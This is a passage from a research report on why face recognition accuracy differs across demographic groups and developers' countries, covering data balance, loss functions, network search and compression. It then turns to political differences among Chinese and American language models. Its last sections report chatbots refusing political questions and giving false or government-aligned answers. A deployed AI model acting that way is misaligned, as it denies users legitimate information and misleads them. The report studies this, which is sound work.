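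The researchers then repeated the training without collecting any new photographs. They changed only how often the training program drew pairs from each continent. In one version it drew from every continent equally, and in another it drew African and Asian pairs three times as often as the rest. A third version adjusted the weights as training went on. If $F_g$ is the current false match rate of group $g$, the new weight before smoothing is

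$$w_g = F_g^{\log_{10} 4},$$

so a group with ten times the false match rate gets four times the weight.

All three versions greatly reduced the differences, and the ratio between the false match rates for Africa and Europe fell from 63 to 2.5. The exact ratios are uncertain because Europe's original rate is based on only about 15 false matches in a million comparisons, but a 25-fold reduction is far too large to be due to chance. The false non-match rate rose slightly as a result.

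The training objective may explain why this worked. Onfido's network learned from triplets, and the program searched batches of 10,240 pairs for the non-matching face in each one. When African pairs made up 0.5% of the data, a typical batch would have held about 50 of them, compared with about 1,700 under equal sampling from the six groups (five continents and one for unknown origin). With equal sampling, the network had to distinguish each African face from many more similar African faces. A map of the feature vectors fits this explanation, because the African faces formed a tight, separate cluster before the change and a looser one afterward.

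Sampling had side effects. When the researchers filled each batch from a single continent, the false match rates for Africa and Asia rose and fell in turn, as if training on one undid what the network had learned from the other. When they weighted the sampling by country, false match rates fell for both sexes, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rose from about two. Bruveris and colleagues also caution that cameras and document designs differ between countries, so ethnicity may not be the only cause of the original gap.

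### Women and men

Researchers can test whether the findings are specific to race by studying sex, because public collections have many photographs of both women and men. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained a 50-layer network 42 times for *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), using three loss functions and seven subsets of each of two public collections. Five of the seven subsets from each collection had the same number of people and photographs but different shares of women.

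The table shows results for the most accurate combination of loss and collection tested, with 22,499 people and 1.89 million photographs in each subset. The figures are false non-match rates for police photographs, in percent, at a false match rate of 0.00001.

| Training set | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 9.09 | 2.29 | 5.21 | 1.65 |
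| 75% women | 1.41 | 2.43 | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| 50% women | 0.76 | 2.55 | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| 25% women | 0.79 | 3.49 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| All men | 0.50 | 5.06 | 0.19 | 2.12 |

A network trained only on women rejected genuine pairs of Caucasian men four times as often as those of women, while a network trained only on men rejected genuine pairs of women ten times as often as those of men. So the composition of the training data can reverse this gap too. But training on equal numbers of women and men did not remove it, and the error rate for Caucasian women was still more than three times the rate for men. Across all loss functions, collections and test sets, men did better in 22 of the 24 comparisons after fully balanced training. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, also found that the gap persisted after training on equal numbers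 of women and men.

The abstract of the 42-network study states that a training set with more men than women minimizes the gap. But in the study's tables, the best combination had the smallest gap on every test set when the training data was 75% women. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, which restates the results, also gives that figure.

Training only on men gave the highest accuracy for men in 20 of 24 cases, but training only on women gave the highest accuracy for women in just 6 of 24. The two subsets differed modestly in age, with more people aged 16 to 29 in the all-female subset and more aged 50 to 69 in the all-male one. In 2012, Klare's trainable algorithm had also done worse on women after training only on women than after training on both sexes.

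Cherepanova and colleagues also studied sex, but for identification. They trained six combinations of network and loss function on celebrity photographs. For every test photograph, they checked whether the most similar photograph among all the others showed the same person. In one experiment, every training set had 3,967 people and 70,000 photographs, and the share of men varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

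With equal numbers of men and women in the training set, all six combinations made about one and a half times as many errors on women as on men. The error rates became equal when only about 10% of the people were men, mostly because the software got worse for men rather than better for women. For a 152-layer network with ArcFace, going from 50% to 10% men raised the error rate for men from 8.7% to 14.4% and the rate for women slightly, from 13.7% to 14.0%.

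The experiment also shows that a small number of examples can have a large effect. This network correctly identified 74.8% of the test photographs of women when the training set contained no women, 81.4% when it contained 10% women, and 86.3% when it contained 50%. More than half of the total gain came from the increase from 0% to 10%.

### What "balanced" can mean

People who call a dataset balanced usually mean that it has equal numbers of people from each group, equal numbers of photographs from each group, or both. The groups may still differ in the quality of their photographs or in how much variety they contain.

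Cherepanova and colleagues varied the number of people separately from the number of photographs. Two of their training sets each had 14,000 photographs of women and 56,000 of men. The first had 793 women, with about 18 photographs of each, and four times as many men. The second had 3,967 women and the same number of men, but only three or four photographs of each woman. A 152-layer network with the CosFace loss identified women correctly in 88.6% of cases after training on the first set but in only 75.3% after training on the second, even though the second had equal numbers of women and men.

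This was partly because the training program followed the common practice of showing each person equally often, so it kept repeating the few photographs of each woman. When the researchers turned this off, networks performed much better with unequal numbers of photographs per person. Gwilliam and colleagues similarly found that adding 12,500 photographs from one group usually helped more when the photographs were of people already in the set than when they were of 1,250 new people. Their starting set had only 10 photographs per person, and the advantage might disappear in a collection that already has hundreds per person.

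Equal quality is harder to measure than equal counts. In Albiero's study of 42 networks, a network trained with one loss function on VGGFace2, a collection of over 3 million pictures, failed almost completely on a set of web photographs. At the required false match rate, it accepted 0.01% of genuine pairs of men. A network trained with the same loss function on the same number of people from a cleaner collection, with only a fifth as many photographs, accepted 41.9%. The researchers suspect that wrong names in VGGFace2 caused the failure. If the names were wrong more often for one group than for another, equal counts would hide a large difference in what the network could learn. BUPT-BalancedFace has a milder problem of this kind, because its Asian and Indian faces are framed differently.

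Equal variety matters because the groups are broad. Bruveris and colleagues compared countries within continents, using the version that adjusted its weights during training, and found a false match rate of about 0.0005 for pairs of people from China, against 0.00008 for Asia as a whole. Two people from China tend to look more alike than two people from anywhere in Asia, which explains part of this sixfold difference. But weighting by country lowered the rates further for most countries, which suggests that the training had also given some populations within the continents too little weight. If a training set is 25% "Asian", that quarter could be almost entirely Chinese, or Indian people could make up much of it if the label were defined differently.

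### Why equal counts need not give equal errors

Training on photographs of one group helps a network recognize another, but not equally in both directions. Gwilliam's network trained only on African faces reached 82.4% on Caucasian faces, while the one trained only on Caucasian faces reached 71.5% on African faces. These were the two groups whose training photographs were framed alike.

A simple model shows the consequence. Suppose a training set has $n_A$ photographs of group A and $n_B$ of group B, and that one photograph of B teaches the network as much about A as $t_{AB}$ photographs of A would. The effective numbers of photographs for the two groups are

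$$E_A = n_A + t_{AB}\,n_B, \qquad E_B = n_B + t_{BA}\,n_A.$$

Let $t_{AB} = 0.2$ and $t_{BA} = 0.5$. With 1,000 photographs of each group, A effectively has 1,200 and B has 1,500. To make these effective numbers equal without enlarging the set, a developer would need about 1,231 photographs of A and 769 of B. In this model, the group that gains less from the other's photographs needs more than an equal share of its own, which may be why Gwilliam's results improved with extra African faces. Real networks don't add up examples this simply, but equal counts still don't guarantee equal effective numbers.

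Even if a network learned equally well from photographs of every group, its error rates on a particular test could still differ between groups. Cherepanova and colleagues tested networks with random weights on equal numbers of women and men, and the networks still identified men more accurately. Because these networks had no training, the difference must come from the test photographs or from how an untrained network processes them. Long hair covering part of the face is one known candidate.

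A test set with the same imbalance as the training set can also hide the effect of that imbalance. Developers often split one collection at random into training and test sets, so a group that is rare in one is also rare in the other. Cherepanova and colleagues trained the 152-layer ArcFace network on a set that was 90% male. On a balanced test set, it made 2.7 times as many errors on women as on men. On a test set that was also 90% male, the ratio was only 1.46, lower than the 1.64 for a network trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women. The ratio fell because the test set contained few other women with whom each woman could be confused.

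### Synthetic training faces

Changing the racial mixture of a real collection also changes its photographers, hairstyles, ages and numbers of pictures per person. Synthetic images could in principle hold these constant. A researcher could take one set of faces, alter the apparent ethnicity of a chosen share of them, and train the same network on the original and altered sets, with the same poses and lighting in both.

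Chandaliya, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Inclusive Face Recognition Through Synthetic Ethnicity Alteration*, tested a way to make training data for such an experiment. They used 45,000 photographs, 15,000 each of Asian, Black and Indian people, to train three generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The trained generators then converted faces of each group in the Racial Faces in-the-Wild dataset to the other two groups. The researchers compared the skin tones with those of real photographs and used four existing recognition systems to check whether a converted face still matched the original person. They did not train a recognition system on the converted faces, so the study helps assess whether the faces are suitable training data but does not show how training on them would affect error rates.

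The method also has a weakness for this purpose, because the generators changed the shape of the eyes and lips and the color of the skin toward what is typical of the target group. To tell two Koreans apart, a network needs to learn how Koreans differ from each other. If the generator gives every converted face much the same Korean features, the altered set could be balanced in number and still teach the network little about variety within the group. The same problem arises earlier, in the generators' own training data, because the team used software to predict the ethnicity of many of the people in it.

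### From retrained networks to commercial products

Wang and colleagues tested four commercial services on the same difficult pairs as their own networks, which allows a rough comparison. Microsoft's service was 7.9 points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on Asian ones, and Amazon's was 5.6 points more accurate. Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, was 1.4 points more accurate on Caucasian faces, while Baidu's service was 1.1 points more accurate on Asian faces. The average gap in favor of Caucasian faces was about 6.6 points larger for the American companies than for the Chinese ones.

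When Wang's team replaced CASIA-WebFace with Equalizedface, the same gap in their own network fell by 4.9 points, from 8.2 to 3.3. This change was about three-quarters of the difference in the gap between these American and Chinese companies. The comparison includes only two companies per country, and Equalizedface differed from CASIA-WebFace in more than its mixture, but the effect of data is clearly not too small to account for the developer origin effect. Onfido's results support this for false matches at a common threshold. Resampling changed a ratio between groups 25-fold, close to the 33-fold contrast between Imperial's and Yitu's algorithms.

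The experiments also suggest that reversing the gap would take a training set weighted heavily toward the other group. Equal mixtures usually left the original group ahead, and the clear reversals came from sets made up entirely of the other group. The billion photographs of Chinese nationals that Yitu reported would be much closer to such a set than to a balanced one. Still, all these networks trained on far fewer photographs than Yitu reported, and the experiments show only that data can produce a gap of this size, not that it did so in a particular company's product. A different network or loss function might have the same effect.

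## What happens when the architecture or the objective is changed instead?

Two networks trained on the same photographs can differ in which groups' faces they confuse, because their architecture and loss function also affect the features they learn. If these choices alone could produce gaps like those in NIST's tests, developers in different countries might get different results from the same training data.

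### Searching for a fairer network

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, trained 29 architectures on two public collections of celebrity photographs. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of 10,177 people, and VGGFace2 has over 3.1 million photographs of 9,131 people. They used subsets balanced between women and men, and trained each architecture 9 to 13 times with different loss functions, learning rates (how far the weights move at each step) and optimizers (the rules for computing each step), for 355 training runs in total.

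They then tested identification. The rank of a test photograph is the number of photographs of other people that are closer to it than a photograph of the same person is. A rank of 0 means the closest photograph shows the right person. Rank disparity is the difference between the average ranks of men and women.

Accuracy predicted this gap poorly. Among networks with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. The number of weights did not correlate significantly with any of the fairness measures. This is evidence against the idea that small networks have larger gaps because they lack capacity, at least when both groups are equally common in the training data.

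Dooley and colleagues next used a program to search for better designs. They started from the dual path network, which had the lowest error on both collections and consists mostly of one repeated block of three operations. The program could use any of nine variants for each operation, giving 729 possible blocks. It also selected the loss function, optimizer and learning rate. It used earlier results to select new candidates, and trained many of them for only 25 passes through the data, reserving the full 100 for promising ones.

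The table lists standard networks and those that the search found. Its last two columns show the results when the researchers also changed the training data by randomly altering the identity labels of some people in the group that the software recognized better. Other researchers had proposed this method to reduce gaps.

| Training photographs | Network | Error | Rank disparity | Error, altered labels | Rank disparity, altered labels |
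|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Found by search | 3.66% | 0.23 | 4.95% | 0.18 |
| VGGFace2 | Dual path | 3.56% | 0.27 | 5.87% | 0.32 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet | 4.09% | 0.27 | 5.73% | 0.45 |
| VGGFace2 | Swin transformer | 5.47% | 0.38 | 5.75% | 0.44 |
| CelebA | Found by search, A | 3.25% | 2.18 | 5.20% | 0.03 |
| CelebA | Found by search, B | 4.14% | 2.27 | 12.27% | 5.46 |
| CelebA | Found by search, C | 3.22% | 1.96 | 12.42% | 4.50 |
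| CelebA | Standard, with ArcFace | 11.30% | 4.60 | 13.56% | 2.70 |

On VGGFace2 the gain over the best standard networks was small. It may also have reduced accuracy, but this is unclear because Dooley and colleagues give the dual path network's error as 3.56% in one place and 3.98% in another. On CelebA the gain looks much larger, but the paper also gives two figures for an ArcFace baseline's error, 11.30% and 4.35%.

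The same kind of change to the data labels almost eliminated the gap in network A but more than doubled it in networks B and C. Some of this could be chance, because the table has no margins of error and a few of the standard architectures gave very different results from one training run to the next. But if the pattern is real, how much a change in the data affects the gap depends on the network.

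Across the 355 runs, the gap varied considerably even though the photographs stayed the same. These results do not establish Dooley and colleagues' conclusion that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves." The search changed the loss, the optimizer and the learning rate along with the block, so the architecture may explain only part of the variation. Equal numbers of women and men also do not make their photographs equally easy to recognize, as the experiments with hair showed.

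The gains partly carried over to other data. The networks found by the search were more accurate than the standard ones on all six other collections tested. The researchers had searched for a small gap between the sexes, so they also checked for gaps between races on Racial Faces in-the-Wild, using five measures of fairness and networks from two training collections. In all ten comparisons, no standard network beat the new ones on both accuracy and fairness, and in five the new ones beat every standard network on both. The paper's claim that the new networks "always" outperformed existing architectures is therefore true of only half the comparisons. For age, the largest accuracy gap between groups was 18.8 points for the new network trained on VGGFace2, compared with 21.1 to 28.9 for the standard ones.

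The gaps may be smaller because the new network encodes less information about sex. When the researchers trained a small classifier to guess a person's sex from the last layer of features, it was right 70% of the time with the new network and 86% to 91% of the time with three dual path networks. In the idealized calculation at the start of this report, weakening the component shared by all women would lower the scores of pairs of different women. Dooley and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they did not measure false match rates at a fixed threshold.

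### A larger margin for some groups

*ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) adds the margin to the angle between a photograph and the center for the person it shows. CosFace instead subtracts its margin from the cosine of that angle.

A margin of this kind can change the gap between groups even when the same margin applies to everyone. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 34-layer network on CASIA-WebFace, once with ArcFace and once with a plain classification loss that has no margin. They measured the average angle between each person's center and the nearest other person's center. With the plain loss, it was 62.7 degrees for Caucasians and 46.2 for Asians, and with ArcFace, it was 67.7 and 55.3. Changing only the loss increased the average angle for Asians by 9 degrees, but three-quarters of the difference between the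 groups remained.

Wang and Deng then replaced the single margin $m$ in the ArcFace formula with a separate margin $m_g$ for each group $g$. Suppose a photograph lies 45 degrees from its own center and 70 degrees from the only other center nearby, and the formula's constant $s$ is 60. With a margin of 0.3 radians (17 degrees), the photograph counts as 62 degrees from its own center, which is still closer than the other center. The loss is about 0.0006, so the photograph hardly changes the weights. With a margin of 0.6 radians, it counts as 79 degrees away, and the loss rises to about 9.5. The larger margin gives the photograph a strong influence on training without any added data.

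A small program trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) adjusted the margins while the face recognition model trained. At each step it could raise, lower or keep the margin for Indian, Asian or African faces, while the margin for Caucasian faces stayed fixed. It was rewarded for reducing the differences between that group and Caucasians in how tightly each person's photographs clustered and how far apart different people's photographs were.

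On BUPT-GlobalFace, the unbalanced collection, adding these adaptive margins to ArcFace raised accuracy from 94.6% to 95.6% for Asian faces and from 93.9% to 94.9% for African faces, and lowered it from 97.4% to 97.1% for Caucasian faces. Accuracy was most even across the four groups when the balanced collection was combined with adaptive margins and no margin for Caucasians. All four groups then scored between 93.9% and 94.5%, compared with 91.2% to 94.2% for the plain loss on the same photographs.

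Wang and Deng tried a simpler rule that gave each group a fixed margin in inverse proportion to its number of photographs. Accuracy on Asian faces was 94.4%, slightly lower than with ordinary ArcFace. BUPT-GlobalFace has more Asian faces than Indian or African ones, so the rule gave Asian faces a smaller margin, even though they were among the hardest for the network. The number of photographs is therefore an unreliable guide to how much extra weight a group needs.

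These experiments also blur the line between data and objective. Let $p_g$ be the share of photographs that training draws from group $g$, $L_g$ the average loss on them and $w_g$ a weight in the loss function. Training minimizes

$$\sum_g p_g\, w_g\, L_g,$$

in which only the product $p_g w_g$ matters. Drawing African photographs three times as often has the same average effect as counting the loss on each of them three times. Onfido's resampling, which the previous section treated as a change in the data, could thus pass for a change in the objective, except that its triplet loss also depended on which faces appeared together in a batch.

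The objective is still a less likely cause of differences between countries than the data, because researchers publish loss functions that anyone can copy, whereas a company's photographs are usually private. Deng helped develop ArcFace at Imperial College London, and within two years Wang and Deng (a different Deng) were using it in Beijing. But companies may also keep their own versions of a loss secret.

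### Training on objects instead of identities

A more drastic change is to stop training the network to tell people apart. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues compared networks trained to recognize faces with networks trained to recognize objects in *Behavioral Signatures of Face Perception Emerge in Deep Neural Networks Optimized for Face Recognition* (2023). An other-race effect appeared in the networks trained on face identity but not in those trained on objects, even when the object networks were also trained to detect faces and were given as many face images.

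A network that only has to decide whether a picture contains a face does not need to learn what distinguishes one White person from another. Unequal experience with faces therefore produced the effect only when the objective also rewarded the network for telling individuals apart. The difference between these objectives shows that the data affects a network only through the objective, but it cannot explain why developers' results diverged in NIST's tests, because all of them presumably trained for identity in some form.

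### Idemia's even search results

Idemia is the best-known commercial case of an altered objective. The program of NIST's *International Face Performance Conference* (2018) lists Idemia researcher Stéphane Gentric as a speaker on November 29. Grother and colleagues cite his talk when discussing changes to the cost function, but they do not give a formula.

The evidence for even rates comes from searches of American police photographs of people aged 20 to 40. Many search algorithms had false positive rates about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men at the same threshold. Grother and colleagues show one from Imperial College London as an example. An algorithm that Idemia submitted in June 2018 had nearly the same rates for Black and White men and women. In a later Idemia algorithm, the typical scores of strangers were also uniform across Asian, Black and White people of both sexes.

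A new training objective may not be the whole explanation, because a search algorithm can also use the database itself. If it simply compared a photograph with each of $N$ enrolled people, its false positive rate would be roughly $N$ times its false match rate, as long as that product was small. Growing the database from 1.6 million to 12 million people would then produce about 7.5 times as many false positives. Yet Grother and colleagues found that Idemia's rates, and those of the other developers with even results, hardly depended on the size of the database. These algorithms probably adjust their scores to the database in some way. One possible adjustment is

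$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $s$ is the score of a candidate and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the photograph's scores against everyone enrolled. A woman whose photograph resembles many strangers has a high $\mu$, so her candidates need a higher raw score to pass the threshold. This would reduce differences between groups without retraining the network or knowing anyone's group.

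Another of NIST's results fits the idea of adjusted scores. With most search algorithms, Black men had fewer false negatives than White men, as expected if Black men's scores were all somewhat higher. Lowering a group's scores removes false positives but also takes away this advantage. NIST lists seven developers whose algorithms were exceptions to the pattern, and three of them (Idemia, Aware and Tevian) also had algorithms with even false positive rates.

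Verification is a better test of the objective, since a one-to-one algorithm has no database to draw on. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that in 2022 the company announced a new verification algorithm, which it said had near-identical false match rates across groups and was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors. "Near-identical" may overstate the result, since in July of that year the lowest ratio in NIST's figures between the worst-affected group and the typical one was still about 6. Even so, Idemia, a French company, apparently got unusually even results in both kinds of test, which its location would not have predicted.

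Idemia has also worked on fairness with Télécom Paris. In its description of a later project, Télécom Paris suggests loss functions that spread groups more evenly over the space of feature vectors. In 2026, Linghu and colleagues were still developing losses that use demographic labels.

### Compression and rare groups

Developers often shrink a trained network so that it can run on a phone or a camera. Pruning sets many of the weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. The training photographs stay the same, so a gap that grows after compression must have a cause besides the data.

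In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of compression on a classifier, not a face recognition system. They trained an 18-layer network to decide whether people in CelebA have blond hair, and repeated the training 30 times at each level of compression to separate its effects from chance. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the additional errors were unevenly distributed.

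| Error | Group | Full network | 95% of weights removed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called blond | Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
| Wrongly called blond | Women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6% |
| Blond hair missed | Men | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |
| Blond hair missed | Women | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |

The researchers emphasize the 50% increase for men and connect it with how rare blond men are in the training data. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training photographs, while blond women make up 14%. With fewer weights, the network keeps the features that help with the most photographs and loses those that help with only a few. For men whom CelebA does not label as young, the rate of wrong "blond" labels doubled.

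In the other half of the table, however, the share of blond women whom the network missed rose by 40% after compression. The share of blond men it missed rose much less, though even the full network missed them most of the time. Whether compression hurt men or women more therefore depends on which error one counts. Hooker and colleagues have good evidence that overall accuracy can hide large changes for particular groups, but weaker evidence that the rarer group always suffers most.

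Complexity, as well as rarity, can make a group vulnerable. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) tested the effects of both a category's complexity and its size. It explains that a network becomes less able to cope with variations such as rotated images as it shrinks, so groups whose pictures vary more in this way lose more accuracy. Moderate compression may do little harm. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) examined networks with 80% to 99.5% of their weights removed and found that a network could lose about 90% of them without becoming substantially more biased, though the problems grew beyond that point.

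In the essay *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), Hooker argued more broadly that blaming the data lets model designers avoid responsibility for their own choices, and that improving a model's design can be easier than improving its dataset. The second point has some merit, because datasets often lack the group labels that a developer would need to balance them. Drozdowski and colleagues likewise list processing steps such as regularization, which discourages extreme weights, as possible sources of bias alongside skewed data.

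The full and pruned networks learned from the same photographs but make different errors, so the data are not the only cause. Compression may still only amplify an imbalance that was already in the photographs. If blond men were as common as blond women, pruning would be less likely to add errors for the men. Hooker and colleagues accept much of this, writing that models reflect the biases of their data unless someone intervenes. The imbalance and the compression can both be necessary for the extra errors, in which case it makes no sense to ask which is the real cause.

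### Why "the share due to data" has no single answer

Suppose developer A trains mostly on group X with a plain loss, while developer B uses balanced data and a loss with a larger margin for group Y. The table shows how many more false matches per million comparisons group Y has than group X. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented example | Plain loss | Group-specific margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly group X | 100 (developer A) | 50 |
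| Balanced data | 40 | 30 (developer B) |

B's gap is 70 smaller than A's. If A switched to balanced data first, the gap would fall by 60, and the new loss would then remove another 10. The data would account for 86% of the improvement. If A changed the loss first, the gap would fall by 50, and balanced data would remove only 20 more, or 29% of the total. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because balanced data helps much less once the loss already gives group Y extra weight, which statisticians call an interaction. Written as a sum, the change is

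$$-70 = \underbrace{-60}_{\text{data alone}} + \underbrace{(-50)}_{\text{loss alone}} + \underbrace{40}_{\text{interaction}},$$

and the last term belongs to neither factor.

One way to get a single answer is to average over the two orders. This average, known as the Shapley value, gives the data 40 of the 70, or 57%. It divides credit fairly, but it does not predict the effect of any single change. A developer in A's position who only balanced the data would reduce the gap by 60, not 40.

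Real experiments show the same problem. Wang and Deng's results allow the calculation for the gap between Caucasian and Asian accuracy, in percentage points.

| | BUPT-GlobalFace | BUPT-BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 4.77 | 2.95 |
| ArcFace | 2.82 | 2.46 |

Changing both the data and the loss, from the top left to the bottom right, reduces the gap by 2.31 points. The data accounts for 79% of this drop if it is changed first and 16% if the loss is changed first. BUPT-GlobalFace is larger than the balanced collection, so the effect of the data may partly reflect size as well as mixture. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

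The answer also depends on how one measures the gap. When trained on BUPT-GlobalFace with the plain loss, the network made 2.09 times as many errors on Asian pairs as on Caucasian pairs, compared with 2.07 times as many with ArcFace. ArcFace reduced errors for both groups by about the same proportion, so it narrowed the gap in percentage points but barely changed the ratio. Wang and Deng write that losses with a margin alleviate racial bias to some extent, which is true only of the gap in percentage points. Nearly all the improvement in the ratio came from the data.

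Even without an interaction, the share of the effect due to each factor depends on how far that factor changes. In another experiment, Wang and Deng compared training sets of 12,000 people, in which either 40% or 70% were Caucasian and the other three groups were equally common. Using the set with fewer Caucasians narrowed the gap between Caucasian and Asian accuracy by 1.3 points with a plain loss and 1.4 with adaptive margins. Switching from the plain loss to adaptive margins narrowed it by 3.5 points with one set and 3.4 with the other. The effects add up here, and the loss accounts for a little over 70% of the total. But 40% and 70% are not far apart. When Gwilliam and colleagues went from training on only Caucasian faces to only Asian faces, the gap reversed. If Wang and Deng had compared data that different, the share due to data would have been much larger.

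NIST's results for the algorithms from Imperial College London and Yitu cover only two of the four combinations of data and methods, those in which each developer used its own. Nobody has published results for Imperial's methods with Yitu's photographs, or for Yitu's methods with Imperial's. Without at least one of these, no one can calculate how much of the difference between the algorithms comes from the data, even as a share that depends on whether the data or the methods are changed first.

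## Do large language models from different countries also behave differently, and why?

Large language models show developer origin effects too, most clearly on political questions. Chatbots from Chinese companies are more likely than American ones to refuse a question about a Chinese dissident, or to answer it as the Chinese government would. As with NIST's face tests, most of the evidence comes from outsiders who test finished products and compare the results by the developer's country. But researchers can study language models in more ways than NIST could study face recognition algorithms, because they can ask one model the same question in several languages and download many models' weights to run or retrain them.

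Political differences between these models can arise in pretraining, in post-training or when a company hosts the model. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues a text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training uses examples, preferences or rewards to teach the model to answer questions and to refuse some of them. The company that hosts the model may also add separate filters that check what users ask and what the model replies.

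### Nineteen models describe 3,991 people

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues tested six models from the United States, four from China, three from Russia and six from other countries. Models answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently, so the researchers used two steps. They first asked a model to describe a politically relevant person, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They repeated this for 3,991 people in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported.

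The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and labeled each person with some of 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or criticism of it. Let $s_{b,t}$ be the average score that models from region $b$ gave to people with tag $t$. Some tags score well everywhere, and some models are kind to everybody. To remove both effects, Buyl and colleagues in effect calculated

$$d_{b,t} = s_{b,t} - \bar{s}_t - \bar{s}_b + \bar{s},$$

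where $\bar{s}_t$ is the tag's average over all regions, $\bar{s}_b$ is the region's average over all tags and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. Suppose Chinese models score a tag at 0.68 when the average for all regions is 0.60, but their average over all tags is also high, at 0.57 compared with 0.52 overall. Only 0.03 remains as a preference for that tag. This is the same logic as the difference in differences for Imperial's and Yitu's algorithms.

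Models from Western countries were relatively favorable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The widest contrast was between Chinese models asked in Chinese and American models asked in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models mostly favored Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the language and the developer differ in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

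Language clearly affects how models answer. When Buyl and colleagues reduced the 61 averages to a few summary dimensions, the first accounted for 54.7% of the variation. It ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and mostly separated answers in English, French and Spanish from answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The differences between regions resembled the differences between their main languages.

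Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favorable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's leaned toward China and Russia, and Alibaba's Qwen leaned toward the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds mainly for the Chinese market while Alibaba also wants to compete abroad. As with Yitu and Deepglint, the developer's country is not enough to predict how a particular product behaves.

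Each model rated its own descriptions, which is a weakness in the scoring. Subtracting the averages removes a model's general tendency to rate text positively, but not a tendency to rate descriptions of dissidents more negatively than another model would. Some regions also had very few models. Arab countries, for example, had two. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, since most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

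### The US government's tests of Chinese models

NIST itself now runs tests of this kind. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones. The absolute rates were therefore fairly low, despite the fourfold difference.

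In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with when it is asked a relevant question. Kimi's score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the two evaluations' scores are not comparable.

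These measurements cover only one government's narratives. They can show that Chinese models are closer to the party's claims than American models are, but not that American models are politically neutral. A similar score for misleading claims by the US government would make the comparison more informative. CAISI also has an institutional interest that NIST's face testers did not have. Its tasks include assessing "adversary" AI, and its news release presented the results as evidence of American dominance.

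Neither CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 nor its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July included a score of this kind. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) gives newer figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In a NewsGuard audit reported in August 2026, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time. The audit used only ten claims, so the percentage could change considerably with a different selection.

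### Refusing political questions

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from censored social media posts, human rights reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and asked most models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

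Chinese models' answers were also shorter and sometimes false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China.

Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching short responses for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know". This method agreed with human and machine judgments more than 90% of the time, but it counts an honest admission of ignorance as a refusal and misses long evasions. They also wrote the questions in June 2023, and DeepSeek was the only Chinese model from 2025 that they tested.

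The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu argue that weaker technology or different customers would have produced similar gaps on these questions too. The smaller gap is weaker evidence against training text as the cause, because Chinese censorship removes text about the same sensitive topics. A model trained without any text about a protest would do badly on questions about it and well on others. Still, missing text explains invented facts better than it explains polite refusals.

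### The same request about different countries

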